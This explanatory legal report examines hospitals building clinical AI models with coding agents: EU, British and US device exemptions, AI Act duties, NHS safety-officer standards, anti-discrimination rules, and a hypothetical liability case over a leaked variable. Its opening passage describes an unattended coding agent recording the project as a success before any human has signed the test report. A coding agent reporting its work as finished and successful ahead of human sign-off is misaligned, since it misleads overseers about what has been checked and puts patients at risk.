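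Both laws are best read as allowing an agent to run unattended if people set its limits beforehand and can explain and sign for the result afterwards. Neither law specifies how much the person signing a test report must read, and a notified body may accept evidence other than a code review. There is still a good argument for making code review part of the quality system, because arguably nobody can honestly sign a test report without having read the code behind it.

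The unattended loop would therefore not by itself prevent the Aachen prototype from complying. A bigger problem is that the loop may end with the agent recording the project as a success before anyone has signed the test report or judged whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

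## Hospital-built models and legal responsibility

When a radiology department builds a clinical model with a coding agent, the hospital usually becomes the model's manufacturer. Unlike most companies that sell clinical models, the department may have no staff who know device law. The European Union and Great Britain exempt hospitals from many of a manufacturer's duties if they use the model only on their own patients and meet certain other conditions. United States law has no such exemption written for hospitals. No exemption from device rules protects a hospital from a claim by an injured patient.

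### The in-house exemption in the European Union

Under certain conditions, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) lets a health institution make and use its own devices without a notified body or a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules. *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), explains how to read those conditions. The MDCG consists of representatives from all member states, and its guidance isn't legally binding.

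| Condition in Article 5(5) | What the hospital must do | What this means for an agent-built model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No transfer | Keep the device within one legal entity | Giving a partner hospital a copy can end the exemption |
| (b) Quality system | Make and use the device under an appropriate quality system | Written procedures should say who reviews the agent's work and who can stop it |
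| (c) Need | Justify that no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs | Someone searches the market before the agent starts |
| (d) Information | Explain the device to the authority on request | A person has to understand how the agent built it |
| (e) Declaration | Publish what the device is and whether it meets the safety requirements | A named person signs |
| (f), (g) Documentation | Describe how the hospital makes the device, its design and its performance, and make it accordingly | The hospital keeps the code, data, test results and log |
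| (h) Experience | Review clinical use and correct faults | Staff compare predictions with what happened to patients |

The model must also meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, including risk management throughout the model's life.

For common tasks, the need condition is probably the hardest to meet. Several companies sell CE-marked software that detects pneumothorax on chest radiographs. A hospital that wants its own model would have to show, for example, that these products miss pneumothorax in too many patients who don't have a chest drain, and it may have to test them on its own images to show this. The exemption doesn't cover devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, so the low cost of using a coding agent, one of its main attractions, is not enough to justify building a model.

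The femoral-head model might have a better case because it measures children's radiographs. One of MDCG's examples of a specific need is a hospital that treats children when the CE-marked devices are only for adults and the measured values differ significantly between children and adults.

MDCG expects the hospital to search the market before making a device for the first time, so the clinician should attach the search result to the specification. If a company later launches an equivalent product that meets the patients' needs, the original justification for starting the project remains valid, but the hospital should begin switching to that product.

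The ban applies to transfers between legal entities. A legal entity can include several hospitals or share a hospital with other entities. Staff may use software remotely as long as the hospital doesn't make it available to another entity.

This complicates external validation. MDCG counts a device as used when it serves the care or diagnosis of a patient, so a test on old images arguably doesn't count as use. But sending the model to a partner hospital for that test could count as a transfer. It is safer for the partner to send its images, with the necessary permission, to the hospital that built the model.

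Coding agents could also let hospitals share instructions for building a model without sharing the model. Under MDCG's guidance, a written procedure for making a device is not a device, so hospitals may share it. A specification and an agent's standing instructions resemble such a procedure. A second hospital could give them to its own agent and train a model on its own patients' data. That hospital would be the manufacturer of a different model and would have its own duty to test it, because the same instructions can lead an agent to write different code. It is less clear whether hospitals may share finished training code on the same basis.

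The exemption excludes manufacture on an industrial scale, which neither the MDR nor MDCG defines. Regulators have to consider the volume of production, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. Running one model on thousands of patients probably isn't industrial-scale manufacture, since MDCG takes that view of laboratory tests that analyse many specimens. The answer would be less clear for a hospital whose agents produce a new model every week.

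A department can't avoid these conditions by calling its model a research tool. Article 5(5) applies if the hospital gives a research product a medical purpose, even if the product carries a notice like the one in the Aachen manual. It also applies if the hospital uses a purchased model for a new purpose, such as using software meant for adults on children.

Member states can add their own restrictions and procedures. JAZMP's *Health institutions manufacturing in-house devices for their own use* describes Slovenia's registration system, and HPRA's *Health institutions* explains how hospitals in Ireland can notify the regulator.

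### How the AI Act treats the hospital

According to joint guidance from the European Commission's coordination bodies, a model under the in-house exemption is not high-risk under the AI Act because it needs no notified body. The duties on data governance, technical documentation and signed test reports then don't apply to the hospital, but it must still follow the Act's other rules, such as the bans on certain practices.

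As a result, the AI Act requires less of a hospital whose model gets no outside assessment than of a company whose model has been assessed by a notified body. The two coordination bodies seem to recognize this problem, since they promise further guidance on in-house AI because of its risks.

A hospital could lose this advantage by failing a condition of Article 5(5), for instance because an equivalent product exists. Its model would then need assessment by a notified body and become high-risk. A hospital that overlooks such a product in its market search could therefore face the full duties of both laws.

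A model can also be high-risk under the entry for emergency triage in Annex III. The guidance's answer about in-house models is based only on device law, so a hospital-built model that sorts emergency radiographs might still be high-risk because of its use. The hospital should plan for the earlier date of December 2027, as a company would.

### Great Britain's exemption

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 exempt hospital-made laboratory tests but not other devices. However, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tells hospitals to treat the exemption as covering all devices, including software, in its *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated on 20 January 2026. The agency calls this a long-standing practice and intends to put it into law. Until then, hospitals that make other devices rely on the agency's policy, which a court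 might not have to follow.

Staff must use the device on the premises of the institution that made it or in the immediate vicinity, and the institution must not transfer it to another legal entity. In one of MHRA's *Illustrative examples*, an NHS trust builds an antibiotic dose calculator that only its own staff use on site, and the calculator qualifies. Software doesn't qualify if patients use it at home or if a separate organisation in the same building uses it.

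Under the condition about premises, it is unclear whether a radiologist may use the hospital's model while reading images at home at night, because the patient is on the premises but the radiologist isn't. The EU guidance is clearer and allows remote use within the same legal entity.

Software development counts as manufacturing in Great Britain. A hospital may have another party do some of the work, but it remains responsible and needs enough control over that work, such as through audits and notice of relevant changes. For a hosted agent, those changes would include a new language model.

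MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* resemble the EU conditions in including a market search, a quality system, technical documentation and a public declaration. They also recommend that hospitals tell patients when a device was made under the exemption and obtain their consent before using it. The guidelines don't explain how a hospital could do this for a model that sorts every chest radiograph in an emergency department.

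### What clinical safety officers sign

In England, two NHS standards each require a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device.

The officer approves three documents under each standard. The risk management plan sets out how the organisation will find and judge hazards. The hazard log lists each way the system could harm a patient, with its causes, its risk and the measures against it. The safety case report presents the argument, based on this evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

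| | DCB0129: the hospital as manufacturer | DCB0160: the hospital as deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer judges | Whether the model is safe as designed | Whether it is safe in this department, with these staff and systems |
| Example of a hazard | The model uses a value that staff record after the prediction time | Staff take "no alert" to mean "normal" and leave the image until morning |
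| Evidence to ask for | The developer's checks of data and code, and the test results | A trial of the new workflow, staff training and a plan for when the model fails |

When a hospital buys a model, its officer receives the manufacturer's documents and can reject them. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, these documents must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed risk assessment. When a hospital builds the model, it must apply both standards, and neither appears to forbid one person from acting as both officers. That person would be assessing their own safety case, so the second signature would add little. A hospital should appoint two people and choose the DCB0160 officer from outside the department that requested the model.

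NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* notes that NHS buyers routinely check compliance with DCB0129 during procurement. A hospital that builds its own model doesn't procure it, so the model also misses this check. Management could replace the check by refusing to connect any model to live records without both safety cases.

Clinical registration doesn't qualify an officer to find a reversed inequality or a leaking variable in code. The officer should therefore ask for the developer's signed review and attach it to the safety case. If no developer has reviewed the code, the hazard log should list the missing review as a separate hazard.

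The standards' legal force is weaker than their wording suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies still only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Since 7 July 2025, the law has allowed for standards that health bodies must comply with, and since 5 February 2026, such standards can also bind IT suppliers. Future versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 are likely to be made under these powers.

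The review may also fill gaps that matter for agent-built models. In focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers said that AI governance was among the subjects missing from the standards and that the current ways of ensuring compliance were insufficient. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

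### How the FDA treats software that a hospital builds for itself

In the United States, a hospital-built model that meets the legal definition of a device counts as one even if the hospital never sells it. The nearest exemption, 21 CFR 807.65(d), covers individuals. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their practice don't have to register with the FDA. They also don't have to submit a premarket notification, the usual route to market for moderate-risk devices, because that requirement applies to those who must register.

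The FDA's guidance on software functions gives the example of a doctor who creates an app to record patients' heart signals. The doctor doesn't become a manufacturer by giving the app to patients or letting colleagues in the same group practice do so, but would become one by promoting it to other doctors in general.

It is unclear how far this exemption applies to a hospital, which is not a licensed practitioner. A radiologist who builds a model for their own practice fits the example fairly well. A hospital group that runs the model in ten emergency departments looks more like a manufacturer. In 2000, the FDA treated hospitals as manufacturers when it applied device rules to those that reprocess single-use devices.

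A hospital might argue that its model is part of a medical service rather than a device. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument about laboratories' own tests and struck down an FDA rule that treated them as devices. The argument seems weaker for software, because when Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, it assumed that software can be a device. No court seems to have decided the question for a hospital's own AI model. Before building a model, a hospital can ask the FDA for its view under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

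### The duty to look for discrimination

Another American rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies whether or not the model is a device. It forbids health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including a hospital's own models.

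Since 1 May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring any of these characteristics, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. They don't always have to remove the variable. Age, for example, may be medically important, but the hospital should know why the model uses it and whether the model works worse for some age groups.

A coding agent can trigger this duty by adding sex or age to a model during an unattended loop. Software can compare the final list of inputs with the six characteristics and alert a reviewer. This check would not flag a model that uses only radiographs, which has no variable for sex but may still miss more cases in women. The duty to identify tools would probably not cover that model, but the ban on discrimination would, so the hospital still needs separate results for each group.

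The rule is part of a 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act that states have challenged in court. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity. Apart from that change, the duty to examine decision-support tools survived, but the government can still revise it, so a hospital should check the current text before it starts using a model.

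### A leaked variable and an injured patient

Suppose a radiologist at a public hospital in the EU asks a coding agent for a model that sorts emergency chest radiographs. The agent may use the image and the patient's record. It includes the total number of radiographs taken during the hospital stay as an input. This number predicts pneumothorax well in old records because doctors order more images after they find a pneumothorax. In live use, the count is always one when a patient's first image arrives, so the model rates most new patients as low risk.

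The test set has the same fault, so the scores look excellent. The radiologist reads the agent's summary and approves the model, and no developer reviews the code. Weeks later, a woman with a collapsed lung drops to the bottom of the list. By the time a doctor opens her image, she has had a cardiac arrest and suffered brain damage.

Her most direct claim may be against the hospital as the maker of a defective product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out the EU's new product liability rules, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and they don't require an injured person to prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product and defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who develops a product "for their own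 use", which describes the hospital.

The hospital has a possible defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the directive defines putting into service as the first use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. A public hospital might argue that treating patients is not a commercial activity.

A similar argument failed at the European Court of Justice in *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001). A Danish hospital dispensary had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and the fluid ruined a kidney before it could be transplanted. According to the judgment on BAILII, the county that ran the hospitals argued that it was not liable because it had not put the fluid into circulation and because public money paid for everything. The court rejected both arguments. The case concerned the old directive,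 whose wording differs, so the question is not fully settled under the new one. Even so, a public hospital would be unwise to rely on this defence.

The woman would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log and code. If she shows that the model breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that the model was defective. The requirements in Annex I of the MDR still apply under the in-house exemption, so breaching one of them could count. If the model was defective and her injury is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

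The hospital can try to disprove each presumption. To test the causal link, a developer could retrain the model without the leaking variable and run it on the patient's original radiograph. Training involves chance, so the developer should repeat this, perhaps 20 times. If 17 of the 20 models put her near the top of the list, the leak probably caused the delay. If only 3 do, the hospital can argue that even a sound model would have missed her. She could reply that without any model, staff would have read the images in order of arrival and reached hers sooner.

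The hospital could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence would be difficult to make here, because checking when staff record each variable would have revealed the leak. Some member states may exclude the defence.

If the hospital had started using the model before 9 December 2026, the old directive would apply. It doesn't mention software, so the woman might first have to show that the model is a product.

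### The radiologist and the other clinicians

National law may also let her sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Courts usually compare a clinician's conduct with that of a competent colleague, but there is hardly any established practice for approving agent-built models, so an expert witness might compare the radiologist's review with published checklists or device standards.

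The radiologist can fairly say that a reader of a plain-language summary could not have found the leak, but that raises the question of why they approved a model whose code nobody had checked. Their defence may depend on what the hospital had asked the signature to cover. A radiologist who signed "I approve the intended use and the operating threshold" has a much better defence than one who signed "I confirm that the model is safe".

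The doctor on duty did not build or approve the model and may have acted reasonably in following the list's order. That decision would be harder to defend if a nurse had reported that the woman was struggling to breathe. If a clinical safety officer signed the safety case, a court could ask whether the officer should have noticed that no developer had reviewed the code.

In many countries, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so the hospital may have to pay damages even if one of these people was at fault. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by having no procedure for code review or by giving the task to someone who can't read code. This liability is the strongest reason for management to define the review points before a department starts using an agent.

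### The agent's vendor

The hospital may want to recover its costs from the company that supplied the coding agent. Commercial terms for such services typically make the customer responsible for checking the output and limit the vendor's liability, often to the previous year's fees. If the hospital had paid €30,000 in fees that year and owed the woman €2 million, it would have to cover €1.97 million itself under such a limit, even if the vendor were at fault. National law may override some of these limits, especially for deliberate or gross misconduct.

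Under the new directive, no contract can limit what a liable company owes the injured person. The woman could therefore claim against the vendor despite its contract terms, but only if the vendor is liable under the directive. A supplier is liable for a defective component that the manufacturer integrates into the product or connects to it. The agent wrote the model's code to the hospital's instructions and had no role after that. It is unclear whether the agent or the code counts as the vendor's component.

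The case against the vendor would be stronger if the finished model sent each patient's notes to the vendor's language model for an answer, because that service would then be connected to the product during use. Even so, a component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A vendor would point out that the specification did not include a prediction time.

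### The same case in England and the United States

In England, the woman would probably sue the NHS trust for negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without proof of fault, but it is uncertain whether software by itself is a product under that Act. The trust's safety documents would be important evidence. A court could find the trust negligent for ignoring DCB0129 and DCB0160, even though the law only requires the trust to have regard to them.

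In the United States, state law would decide the case. Claims against the radiologist and the doctor on duty would usually be for malpractice. Many American doctors are not hospital employees, so the hospital may deny responsibility for their mistakes. The patient could still claim that the hospital was careless in approving the model. Strict product liability is less likely to help her, because it generally applies to commercial sellers and courts often treat hospitals as service providers. Those court decisions mostly concern products that hospitals bought, and a court might treat a model that the hospital built itself differently.
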